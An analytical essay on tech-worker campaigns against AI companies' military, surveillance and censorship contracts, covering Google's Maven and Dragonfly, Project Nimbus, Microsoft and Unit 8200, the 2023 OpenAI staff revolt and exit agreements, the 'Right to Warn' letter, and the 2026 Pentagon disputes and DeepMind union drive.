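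The drone project continued, and Palantir, a software company that does a lot of military and intelligence work, took over much of it. Anduril, Amazon and Microsoft also had a part. In May 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the programme's later version, the Maven Smart System, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to about $1.3 billion. American officers have said they used Maven to help find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024.

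Belfield's *Activism by the AI Community* describes AI employees as possible "veto players", people whose agreement any change requires. On this view, leading AI companies would do military work only if the government, the managers and the staff all consented. Google's staff did veto Google's participation, but the government needed only one willing company with enough skill. Belfield points out that Palantir is less exposed to public opinion than Google because it relies on a few large clients. Nobody has shown how much time the Pentagon lost by changing suppliers.

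Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, six years and eight months after making it. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, defended the new principles in a co-written post, arguing that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. In 2019 he had advised researchers who disliked what a company was doing to "vote with their feet" (quoted in Belfield). Some employees complained on internal message boards, but Google did not restore the pledge, and staff were opposing Pentagon work again in 2026.

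### Dragonfly

In August 2018 the news site The Intercept revealed that Google was secretly building a search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would hide whatever the Chinese government censored. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness and a role in ethical reviews. Two of them wrote in an accompanying email that organising against one project after another was "unsustainable ethics whack-a-mole". In November a smaller group publicly asked Google to cancel Dragonfly. Jack Poulson, a senior scientist, had already resigned over what he called a "forfeiture of our values" (quoted in Abdalla, 2025, *$100,000 or the Robot Gets it! Tech Workers’ Resistance Guide*).

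Politicians objected too. Vice-President Mike Pence told Google in October to end the project, and members of Congress from both parties questioned the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about it in December. He answered that Google then had no plans to launch a search engine in China.

By then the Dragonfly engineers had lost the search data they relied on. It came from 265.com, a Chinese website owned by Google that passed visitors' searches on to the search engine Baidu. The team had used it to work out which results a censored search engine would have to remove. According to The Intercept, Google's privacy staff had not reviewed this use of the data and were furious when they learned of it from the press. After they complained, managers cut off the data. The team turned to searches by Chinese speakers in other countries, which were much less useful, and managers moved some of the engineers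 to other work. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had terminated Dragonfly.

Abdalla counts Dragonfly's cancellation as a success for worker action. This is fair if the workers include the privacy staff and whoever leaked the project. Politicians and most privacy staff could not have objected to a project they had not heard of, so the leak probably mattered more than anything that followed. The privacy staff then had the authority to take away something the project needed. That authority did not depend on rare technical skill or large numbers. The effect of the 1,400 signatures is much harder to judge. Google also lacked the Chinese government's permission to launch, and relations between the United States and China were getting worse, so Dragonfly might have stalled even without any protest.

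### Contracts that outlasted the protests

In November 2018, Microsoft won a $479 million contract to adapt its HoloLens headset to show American soldiers maps, targets and night vision in their field of view. In February 2019, employees demanded that Microsoft cancel the contract because the army wanted the headset to increase soldiers' "lethality". Nedzhvetskaya and Tan record 290 signatures, from about 0.2 per cent of the company's more than 130,000 employees.

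Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that the company would not withhold technology from the elected governments that protect people's freedom. Microsoft had already told employees who objected to military work that they could ask to move to another team. This kind of offer removes most of the effect of refusing, because the objectors leave the project one at a time.

In 2021 the army gave Microsoft a production contract for the headset worth up to $22 billion. Soldiers who tested it complained of headaches, nausea and eyestrain, and Congress cut its funding. In February 2025 Microsoft announced that Anduril would take over the programme, while Microsoft supplied the cloud computing. The headset's problems had nothing to do with the employees' letter, so the handover is not evidence that their campaign worked.

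Amazon's face recognition software, Rekognition, is a harder case to judge. In May 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and dozens of other groups asked Amazon to stop selling it to governments. In a letter the next month, about 500 employees cited the ACLU's work and also asked Amazon to stop serving Palantir and other companies that helped immigration enforcement. Amazon went on selling Rekognition to the police for two more years. It announced a one-year moratorium on police use in June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd and just after IBM said it would leave the face recognition business. In May 2021 Amazon extended the moratorium indefinitely.

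Boag and colleagues present this as the result of years of work by researchers and campaigners. Their timeline includes a 2016 report on police databases and a 2018 study that found that face analysis software made more mistakes with women and darker-skinned people. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* likewise traces the employees' and investors' activism to nonprofit research and advocacy. Amazon's staff helped to keep attention on the issue, but the timing suggests that the street protests and IBM had more influence. Similarly, Microsoft employees asked their company in 2020 to drop its contract with the Seattle police. Microsoft ignored that demand, according to Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, but soon stopped supplying face recognition to the police.

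In 2021 Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to provide cloud services to the Israeli government, including its armed forces. More than 90 Google workers and 300 Amazon workers condemned it in an anonymous letter to The Guardian, which *Design Concept* (2026) dates to 12 October that year. They feared Israel would use the technology against Palestinians. On 16 April 2024, during the war in Gaza, Google employees occupied offices in New York and California, including that of Google's cloud chief. Police arrested nine people. Google fired 28 employees the next day and about 20 more the following week. Some of those fired said they had only watched, and many complained to the US labour board.

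The protesters were about 0.03 per cent of Alphabet's staff, and the sit-ins did not withhold any work that Nimbus depended on. Google also had less freedom to withdraw than it had had over Maven. Israeli officials had said in 2021 that the contract did not let the companies shut down services in response to a boycott. Abdalla identifies such clauses and harsher treatment of activists as ways companies have adapted since 2018. Under such a clause, a company that gave in to protesters would have to pay for breaking the contract as well as lose the income from it.

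| Campaign | Employees who took part | What the company stood to lose | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google: Maven | 3,000 to 5,000 signers, nine refusals, about a dozen resignations | A $9 million contract and possible later work | Google left, and others continued the work |
| Google: Dragonfly | About 1,400 signers | A chance to return to China | Google ended it, under several pressures |
| Amazon: face recognition | About 500 signers | Unpublished | Amazon barred police use two years later |
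| Microsoft: army headset | 290 signers | A $479 million contract | Microsoft continued for six more years |
| Google and Amazon: Nimbus | About 400 signers in 2021, about 50 dismissals in 2024 | A $1.2 billion contract | Both companies continued |

Maven, the cheapest contract in the table, is the only one that a company clearly gave up because its staff objected, which fits McAlevey's rule. But it also attracted the most signatures, and it came first, when managers had no practice in dealing with such protests. Five famous cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most.

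### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 25 September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of its services to Unit 8200, the Israeli army's electronic intelligence unit. Campaigners were demanding that it end all its work for the Israeli military, so this was at most a partial success for them.

Employees had been protesting for more than a year under the name No Azure for Apartheid (Azure is Microsoft's cloud service). They circulated petitions, held a vigil and interrupted executives' speeches. In May 2025 the software engineer Joe Lopez disrupted Nadella's keynote address at a company conference, and Microsoft dismissed Lopez and several others. That month Microsoft also said that an internal and an external review, started after employees and the public raised concerns, had found no evidence that Israel had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It admitted that it could not see what customers did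 on their own servers. The protests had led to these reviews but not yet to any change.

The decisive new information came from reporters. On 6 August The Guardian and two Israeli news outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200 was using Azure to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the material was in a data centre in the Netherlands. The campaigners had objected on moral grounds to Microsoft's whole relationship with Israel's military, whereas the reporters described a specific customer carrying out mass surveillance of civilians, which Microsoft's terms of service already forbade. Their sources included leaked company documents and people at Microsoft, so some employees may have had more influence by talking to journalists than they could have had by demonstrating.

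Nine days later, Microsoft hired a law firm to run a second review. The reviewers searched Microsoft's accounts, emails and contracts, but not the unit's stored data, which belonged to the customer. They found support for parts of the story, including the unit's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian when he announced the decision. By then, protesters had set up a camp at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied Smith's office, and Microsoft had fired four more employees.

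The reporting probably did most to bring about the decision, which came seven weeks after the article, whereas the protests had gone on for more than a year. The review let executives justify the decision without conceding anything to the protesters. But if its staff had been content, Microsoft might have treated the article as an ordinary compliance problem, and perhaps acted more slowly. The effects of the reporting and the protests are hard to separate because the camp and the occupation took place after the article appeared.

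The decision had a limited effect. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The Guardian's sources said that Unit 8200 had moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If they were right, Microsoft stopped hosting the recordings, but the surveillance could continue with another supplier, as the drone project had after Google left.

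### Counting many campaigns

Researchers have tried to look beyond famous cases by collecting as many as possible. The main source is the Collective Action in Tech archive, which Nedzhvetskaya and Tan helped to build. They searched a news database for articles in which a word such as "petition" or "strike" appeared within 25 words of a term for employees. To be included, an action must involve at least two workers acting together on an issue of concern beyond their own company. The number of recorded actions tripled each year from 2017 to 2019, though some of that growth may be because journalists had started to look for such stories.

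Boag and colleagues divided the archive's entries on ethical issues up to 2021 into 150 actions, including 73 letters or petitions, 13 meetings or rallies and 11 protest strikes. Tech workers had therefore relied heavily on voicing objections and seldom stopped work. The study gives no success rate. It describes three campaigns in detail, against Maven, face recognition and a proposed registry of Muslims in the United States, all chosen because they had succeeded.

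The registry campaign shows how hard it can be to define success. In December 2016 tech workers began signing a pledge not to help build databases that target people by religion or national origin, and 2,843 eventually signed. Ten large tech companies made similar promises, and the Trump administration did not pursue the registry. But no company had a contract to build one, so the companies had no such work to give up, and the government may have dropped the idea for other reasons.

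Nedzhvetskaya and Tan found that only 25 of the more than 300 actions in the archive from 2010 to 2020 involved AI, and that ten of those opposed particular contracts. They did not record how the actions ended. Some targets gave way quickly when they gave up little by doing so. In April 2018, 50 researchers said they would boycott a South Korean university that they suspected of developing autonomous weapons with an arms company, and the university soon promised not to develop such weapons. A year later, more than 2,500 Google employees and supporters objected to a member of the company's new AI ethics council, and Google dissolved the council within days.

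So there is no reliable figure for the share of contract campaigns that succeed. The nearest figure is for a different kind of dispute. *No Simple Fix* (Nedzhvetskaya and Tan, 2024) covers 71 incidents between 2008 and 2023 in which AI harmed workers, such as software that rated teachers unfairly. It counts an incident as fixed if the employer repaired or dropped the system or paid compensation. One table gives the share fixed as 26 per cent, but the others imply 46 per cent. They show six fixes in one group of seven incidents and give those six as 18.2 per cent of all fixes, which makes 33 fixes in total.

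In those seven cases, workers with scarce skills had complained about software that managed them. Their high success rate supports the idea that employers are more responsive to workers who are hard to replace, but seven cases are very few. The rate may also be high because employers find it easier to repair a faulty rating system than to give up a customer.

All these studies depend on press coverage, which can distort the success rate in either direction. Suppose that 20 of 100 campaigns succeed, and newspapers report half the successes but only a tenth of the failures. Readers would see ten successes and eight failures, a success rate of 56 per cent. But if managers quietly drop a project after a few engineers object, journalists may never hear about it, and the published rate would be too low. Nedzhvetskaya and Tan noticed a related problem with internal complaints, which seemed to work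 every time in some of their groups. Workers whose complaints failed tended to go to a court or a newspaper, so their cases ended up in a different category.

The archive also over-represents places and companies that the English-language press covers. Of the actions it lists up to 2020, 84 per cent took place in North America, in Europe or online, and 58 per cent at seven American companies. It has 25 AI-related actions for a decade, while the China Labour Bulletin counted 45 strikes by Chinese food delivery workers in 2019 alone, some of them over the algorithms that set delivery times. Collective Action in Tech, which compiles the archive, says it aims to build "counter-power" against the industry, so it is not a neutral source.

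Abdalla independently counted employee actions at Google and Microsoft, including those by individuals. A search of American newspapers up to March 2025 returned 11,859 articles, in which Abdalla found 153 actions. Anonymous leaks and passive internal protests such as petitions each made up 22 per cent of the actions, and lawsuits 16 per cent. Pay, benefits and employment status were the most common cause, at 28 per cent, while opposition to war or to Israel's treatment of Palestinians accounted for 14 per cent.

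The overlap between Abdalla's list and the archive was only about 40 per cent, so each must miss many actions. If two independent searches each found 150 actions and had 60 in common, the usual estimate of the true total would be 150 × 150 ÷ 60, or 375, and the two searches together would have missed 135. The real number could be higher, because both searches tend to find the same famous cases. It could also be lower, because Abdalla included resignations and other individual acts that the archive deliberately leaves out.

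Abdalla also says that successes have become rarer as companies have learned to resist, but does not measure this. The failure over Nimbus fits the claim better than Microsoft's partial retreat does. The number of reported actions at Google and Microsoft has fallen since its peak in the late 2010s, possibly because employees are more afraid of dismissal or because editors have lost interest.

Dismissals can also carry a legal risk for employers. In 2019 Google fired several employees who had been active in protests, including protests against working with US border agencies. The labour board's acting general counsel later concluded that Google had arguably broken the law in three of the dismissals.

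Campaigns can also have effects beyond cancelled contracts. Tan, Luka and Mazo (2025), in *Unlikely Organizers*, found that when tech workers protested over a social issue, workers at the same company were more likely to campaign over their own pay or conditions six months to a year later. They think that protesting together builds solidarity, and that the conflict with managers then gives people a reason to organise. A failed campaign against a contract might therefore strengthen the next campaign, unless the company has dismissed the people who would have led it.

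## The OpenAI staff revolt of 2023 and the dispute over leaving terms

At Google, Microsoft and Amazon, no more than about 6 per cent of a company's staff signed any of the letters against contracts. At OpenAI in November 2023, 97 per cent of the staff signed a letter threatening to resign, and the board gave in within two days. The signatories wanted Sam Altman reinstated as chief executive and were not trying to change what OpenAI built.

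A nonprofit controlled OpenAI, and its board had a duty to put humanity's safety ahead of the company's success. Two senior employees helped persuade the board to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a board member, sent the three outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of lying and of setting executives against each other. He later testified that most of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but waited until most directors were no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

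### From dismissal to return

Field (2026) reports in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that Sutskever and the outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, signed the document dismissing Altman on Thursday 16 November. They told him by video call on Friday 17 November, made Murati interim chief executive and removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. Brockman resigned. In public, the directors said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, heard the news moments before the public did.

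Over the weekend, Altman gathered investors, lawyers and executives at his house in San Francisco to plan his return, and hundreds of employees posted hearts online to support him. The directors briefly discussed a merger with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge. Sutskever testified that practical obstacles prevented it.

Talks about Altman's return failed on Sunday 19 November. The board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch, and Sutskever told staff that Altman was definitely not coming back, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*.

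At 12:17 a.m. California time on Monday, The Information reported that Microsoft was hiring Altman, Brockman and some of their colleagues. By 6:49 a.m. it was reporting the staff letter, whose signers demanded that every director resign and that a new board reinstate Altman and Brockman. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) tracked the number of signers during the day, *OpenAI Staff Threaten to Quit Unless Board Resigns* gives a figure for that afternoon, and The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) gives the total at the end of Monday.

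| Monday 20 November, Californian time | Signatures | Share of about 770 staff |
|---|---|---|
| Early morning | 505 | 66% |
| By early afternoon | more than 700 | over 90% |
| 2:10 pm | 738 | 96% |
| End of the day | 747 | 97% |

Sutskever was among the signers and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. The board held out until late on Tuesday 21 November, when OpenAI announced a deal, and by Wednesday 22 November Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats. D'Angelo stayed on the board, joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary.

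### Why the threat was credible

Microsoft removed much of the usual risk of resigning. In their letter, quoted in SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis. Here's what you need to know*, the staff told the board that Microsoft had assured them it had jobs for everyone. Microsoft also ran the data centres where OpenAI trained its models, so the signers could expect enough computing power there. Jones (2023) reported in *Sharks are circling OpenAI on the hunt for AI talent* that the software company Salesforce was also trying to recruit them. If they left, the board would have almost nobody to train replacements.

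The staff also had a lot of money at stake, which gave them a reason to threaten to leave, although shares normally discourage people from leaving. They were about to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The lead buyer, Thrive Capital, suspended the deal within hours of Altman's dismissal, and Fortune (2023) judged it almost certain to fail without him. Best of AI, a news digest, puts a typical equity package at $2 million over four years. An employee who had earned half of that would have $1 million of shares. If she stayed and the company collapsed, they would be worth little, so she would lose hardly anything more by leaving for Microsoft. If she signed the letter and Altman returned, she could sell them.

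The threat was partly a bluff. The signers wrote only that they "may choose to resign", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. The technology site Wccftech reported that most did not want to work for Microsoft, and a former employee quoted in DailyAI's *OpenAI employees confess to using open letter as a bargaining chip* called the letter "sort of a bluff that ultimately worked". But the directors could not tell who was bluffing. If one signer in ten had left, OpenAI would have lost about 75 people. If they had all been technical staff, that would equal more than a quarter of the people OpenAI credited on GPT-4.

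Colleagues could see who had signed, and they called and messaged people who hesitated. When 505 employees had signed, about 265 had not. By the end of the day only about 23 remained, and they could expect Altman to notice their missing signatures if he returned. Granovetter's model would produce the same rapid rise, but it doesn't distinguish between people who join because they agree and those who fear being left out.

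Some signers had other reasons. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told a jury in 2026 that she signed because she feared the staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. One employee told Business Insider that Altman was "not the best CEO" but that millions of dollars were at stake. The 747 signatures are therefore good evidence that the staff wanted the company to survive, but weaker evidence that they trusted Altman.

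Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, refused to sign, according to his own account in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*. OpenAI dismissed him the following year, citing a leak, so his case doesn't prove that refusing was dangerous.

### Who organised the letter

More evidence about the letter came out in a lawsuit against OpenAI by Elon Musk, one of its founders, which went to trial in spring 2026. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman asked whether it was time to send the board the employees' letter. Murati answered that it "wouldn't matter" because the directors did not care if everyone quit. She was the first to sign the letter, and told a Microsoft executive that Sutskever had signed "our petition".

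So Altman knew about the letter, and discussed when to send it, before the board received it. The messages don't show who wrote it, and staff might well have organised one without any executives. But the most senior manager still at the company signed first, so this was not a revolt by junior employees against their managers.

Murati had also supplied much of the evidence against Altman. Bensinger and Babu (2026) report her testimony that she wanted him to stay as chief executive and that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". Sutskever testified that he signed to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune (2026). He had not expected employees to feel strongly about the dismissal either way, and he said the directors had rushed it because they were inexperienced.

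Toner was more critical of Murati, testifying that Murati had no interest in telling her own team how much she had influenced the board. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind".

Both insiders changed sides within three days, and neither had explained the complaints to the staff. Sutskever and the outside directors had enough votes to dismiss Altman, but they had done nothing to persuade the staff who would have to work without him.

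### What the revolt did to the board

The staff letter was probably decisive, though investors might have forced the board to give way without it. They had been pressing the board to bring Altman back since Friday, but it appointed Shear on Sunday anyway and gave in only after nearly all the staff had threatened to leave. The signers had the support of the chief executive, the investors and a rich prospective employer, all of whom would probably oppose employees who tried to stop a profitable release.

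Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* argues that the board could have used those five days to recommit OpenAI to slow, cautious development, but that most employees preferred a more ordinary start-up with valuable shares. On that view, the staff prevented a redirection. But it's uncertain whether the board would have changed much. Toner testified that it acted on a pattern of behaviour, including resistance to its oversight, rather than a single cause. The board had not proposed cancelling or delaying a particular model.

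The revolt weakened the board as a check on Altman. Taylor and Summers joined after close conversations with him. The departing directors had insisted on an inquiry into his conduct, and a law firm carried one out, but its findings never appeared as a written report, according to thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, a commentary on a New Yorker investigation. Altman rejoined the board in March 2024. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* notes that, of the four directors who had dismissed him, only D'Angelo was still at OpenAI when *GPT-4.1* came out in 2025. The new directors could still legally dismiss Altman, but they knew what had happened to the directors who did so in 2023. Employees who feared a release also had less reason to take their worries to the board.

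A much smaller group may once have stopped one of Altman's plans. In OpenAI's early years, according to the same New Yorker investigation, executives considered raising money by setting governments against each other, so that each would fear not paying. They abandoned the idea after several employees talked about quitting. Page Hedley, a former adviser, thought Altman gave more weight to losing staff than to the risk of a war between great powers. Brockman says the plan was never serious, in which case the employees changed little. Even if he is wrong, OpenAI gave up an idea it was still only considering.

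### The exit agreements

Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led a team working on how to control highly capable AI, both left OpenAI in May 2024. OpenAI had promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, a promise Leike called "a pretty effective retention tool". Four people who worked on or near the team told The New Yorker that it got 1 or 2 per cent.

On 17 May the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been making departing employees sign an agreement never to criticise the company or acknowledge that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left that spring, had refused to sign and expected to lose his equity.

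Someone with a $2 million package who left after three years would have lost about $1.5 million by criticising OpenAI. This removed one of the main advantages of leaving, which is that people can speak freely about an employer they no longer depend on.

Altman replied the next day that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. He apologised for the clause and wrote that he "did not know this was happening", according to *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. Vox then obtained company documents, signed by Altman and other executives, that allowed OpenAI to take back vested shares (Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*). Altman may have signed them without reading that part, but the documents made his denial much less convincing.

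Six days after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares. It also dropped the ban on criticism from its standard paperwork and released most people who had already agreed to it. A few former employees and a reporter had changed a company rule without threatening to withhold any work. Their demand was easy to meet, since OpenAI said it had never used the clause that let it cancel shares, and keeping the clause would have put off recruits who expected to be paid largely in shares.

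The change seems to have lasted. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked to submit a brief in Musk's case, according to Fortune (2025). One of them, Todor Markov, who had moved to Anthropic, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew about the exit agreements. Under the old terms, a former employee who had signed could have lost their shares for saying this.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

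On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, were from Google DeepMind. Six stayed anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda was the only current employee to sign by name.

They argued that AI companies know far more about the dangers of their systems than governments or the public do, and have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. Employees could tell outsiders, but ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report something illegal, and many of the risks that worried the signers were not yet regulated. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

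1. Companies would not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or punish critics by interfering with their vested shares.
2. They would set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let staff raise such concerns openly, including in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
4. They would not punish staff who published confidential information about risks after other channels had failed. Until an adequate anonymous channel existed, staff could go straight to the public.

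OpenAI had already conceded most of the first demand twelve days earlier. In October 2024 it published its policy for raising concerns, which gave staff an anonymous hotline but not the independent organisation that the signers wanted. No frontier AI company is known to have accepted the fourth demand, which would have let employees decide when secrecy should end. The signers had little means of making the companies agree, because only five of them still worked there and none threatened to stop working.

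Neither campaign changed the law directly. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, to investigate whether OpenAI's agreements had illegally discouraged staff from reporting to the authorities. California's legislature was already considering an AI safety bill with whistleblower protections when the "Right to Warn" letter appeared, but the governor vetoed the bill that September. A narrower California law, signed a year later, protects some employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities and requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel. The law comes close to meeting the letter's second demand but does not protect an employee who goes to a newspaper. The letter's thirteen signers gave legislators a clear account of why existing protections fell short, but California would probably have acted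 without them, given the earlier bill.

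## Staff opposition to military AI contracts in 2026

Early in 2026 the US Defense Department pressed AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that kill without human control, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop either limit. The department then ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a "supply chain risk" (Nolan, 2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*). Anthropic challenged the label in court.

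During the standoff in late February, employees of Google and OpenAI published a joint letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". They asked their leaders to refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing people without human oversight. By early March, about 800 people at Google (roughly 0.4 per cent of the staff of its parent company, Alphabet) and 100 at OpenAI (roughly 2 per cent) had signed. The signers argued that the Pentagon was relying on each company's fear that the other would give in, and that this could work only while neither workforce knew where the other stood. The letter was meant to create that common knowledge, but it did not say what the signers would do if their executives ignored them.

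OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the government's move against Anthropic. Sam Altman said the agreement protected the same two limits. Employees, customers and outside lawyers criticised the wording. Within days, Altman admitted that the company had rushed, and OpenAI added a clause against deliberate domestic surveillance of Americans. The contract still went ahead. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led OpenAI's robotics hardware work, resigned over it in March.

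### Google's classified contract

Alex Turner, who worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind, spent months trying to prevent a similar deal there. *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* describes the 25-page counter-offer he wrote, with contract language and ways to oversee how the Pentagon used the models. He sent it to Demis Hassabis, who passed it to senior policy staff. Junior staff reviewed it first, and the senior staff never replied to him.

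In April more than 600 Google employees, about 0.3 per cent of Alphabet's workforce, signed a letter asking the company to stay out of classified military work. At least five times as many had signed the Maven letter in 2018, when the company was less than half the size. Google signed the Pentagon contract anyway. Senior managers had earlier insisted that it would not, according to Turner's account in Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*. Turner, who resigned in June, learned of the deal from a group chat on the messaging app Signal, and he says Google never announced it internally.

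Turner says the contract reportedly has even fewer restrictions than OpenAI's. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that the Pentagon may use the models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract also sets limits on using them for autonomous weapons, for choosing targets or for mass surveillance inside the United States unless people oversee the work appropriately. The effect of these restrictions depends largely on who decides what oversight is appropriate. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher who resigned from DeepMind in October, told the BBC that Google seemed to have no right to veto the Pentagon's uses and little ability to see them. If he is right, Google cannot enforce the contract's restrictions.

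Turner had also tried to win over Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and a leader of its Gemini models, whose departure he thought would be a disaster for the company. If Dean had credibly threatened to resign, it might well have worried executives more than the 600 signatures did. But few people have that much leverage. Those who do often helped build the company, and they may think they can do more good by staying and keeping their influence.

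### Why executives' own views mattered

Anthropic's staff got the outcome that Google's staff wanted, and the main difference seems to have been the views of the people in charge. Suppose a contract is worth 10 units to a company, and the risk of losing researchers over it reduces that value by 4. If the executives' own moral objection reduces it by another 8, they refuse the contract, though they would have signed it without the staff pressure. Executives with no objection of their own sign despite the same pressure.

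This doesn't show that staff pressure decided the outcome at Anthropic. If Amodei's objection was worth 12, he would have refused even if every employee had favoured the deal. Anthropic also attracts people who share its founders' worries, so the agreement between staff and executives may reflect whom the company hires. There is better evidence of staff influence from later in the year, when Curi reports that researchers complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a settlement with the Pentagon, though without saying what they did. They may have influenced the company mainly by making it harder for executives to retreat from a position they had already taken in public.

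OpenAI falls between the two. Altman had claimed to share Anthropic's limits, so critics could ask him to put them in the contract, and he gave up little by adding a clause against something he said the company would never allow. Some customers were also cancelling their subscriptions, which gave him another reason to act. Google's executives had dropped the company's pledge on weapons and surveillance in 2025, so the letter's signers had no current promise to hold them to.

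Even after Anthropic refused, the Pentagon had other AI suppliers. Nolan lists Google, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon among the companies that had agreed to similar contracts by May. The Pentagon could therefore punish one supplier and turn to the others, much as it did when Google left Maven. The joint letter was meant to prevent this, but it would have worked only if executives at several companies had refused together.

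### The union drive at DeepMind

In May 2026, employees at Google DeepMind's London office began trying to form what would be the first union at a frontier AI company. The Communication Workers Union (CWU) announced that 98 per cent of its members there had voted to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to negotiate with the union on behalf of about 1,000 people. It did not say how many members had voted. The result could mean 49 of 50 people or 490 of 500, which would be about 5 or 49 per cent of the staff the union hoped to represent. Google pointed out that the workforce as a whole had not voted.

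The members had four demands:

1. Google would end the use of its AI by the Israeli and US militaries.
2. It would restore the pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms.
3. It would set up an independent body to oversee ethics.
4. Individual employees could refuse to work on projects they found morally wrong.

One employee told The National (*Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military*, 2026) that management had ignored two earlier petitions, each with hundreds of signatures, and had answered questions at staff meetings with lines from the communications team. If negotiations failed too, members would discuss a "research strike", in which they would stop work on improving Gemini.

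On 19 May, Google refused to recognise the union voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. According to Reuters' *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body* (2026), this opened a negotiating period of 20 working days, which the two sides could extend. If such talks fail, a union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee, an independent tribunal that can make an employer recognise the union.

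The government's guide *Statutory Recognition* sets out the rules for applications from 30 October 2026. The tribunal can recognise a union without a ballot if more than half of the workers concerned are members. If it orders a ballot, the union needs only a majority of those who vote, so in an office of 1,200 where 300 voted, 151 votes would be enough. Earlier law also required support from at least 40 per cent of the whole group, which would have been 480 people. Once the tribunal has accepted an application, the same union cannot apply again for the same group for three years, even if the application fails.

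Winning the vote might still not give the members a say over military contracts. Recognition imposed by the tribunal covers bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and entitles a union to consultation about training. Google named the same three bargaining subjects when it declined the request in May, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* adds that business strategy and corporate governance are understood to be out of scope. Google could agree to discuss more than the law requires, but the members would have to persuade it. The vote would help them mainly by giving them an organisation and showing how many colleagues support it.

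By 1 December the staff had not yet held their ballot, but it was approaching. Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, puts the number of employees covered at 1,200. The organisers hoped that more than half would take part. The law does not require this, but it would make the result harder for Google to dismiss. Managers had first argued that unions were undemocratic, but had since fallen back on the legal argument that employees could negotiate over hours and holiday pay but not over which contracts the company took.

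Google has been more accommodating to another union elsewhere in Britain. In November it let Prospect hold meetings in its offices and contact about 7,000 employees, including YouTube's, according to UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*. The agreement excludes DeepMind, where a separate arrangement was expected. Google said it signed the agreement to comply with a new employment law. Prospect talked about pay, flexible working and the introduction of AI, which are much easier for a company to discuss than its largest government customers.

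### Sofia Liguori's case for a strike

Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind in London, left on 20 October 2026 after three years. She had worked on using AI to route electricity through power grids. According to the newsletter HR NEWS, she then told The Intercept and Democracy Now that she had learned about Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel, when the company fired American colleagues who protested against it in 2024. London had no organised opposition then. She wore a Palestine hoodie to the office and didn't know what else to do.

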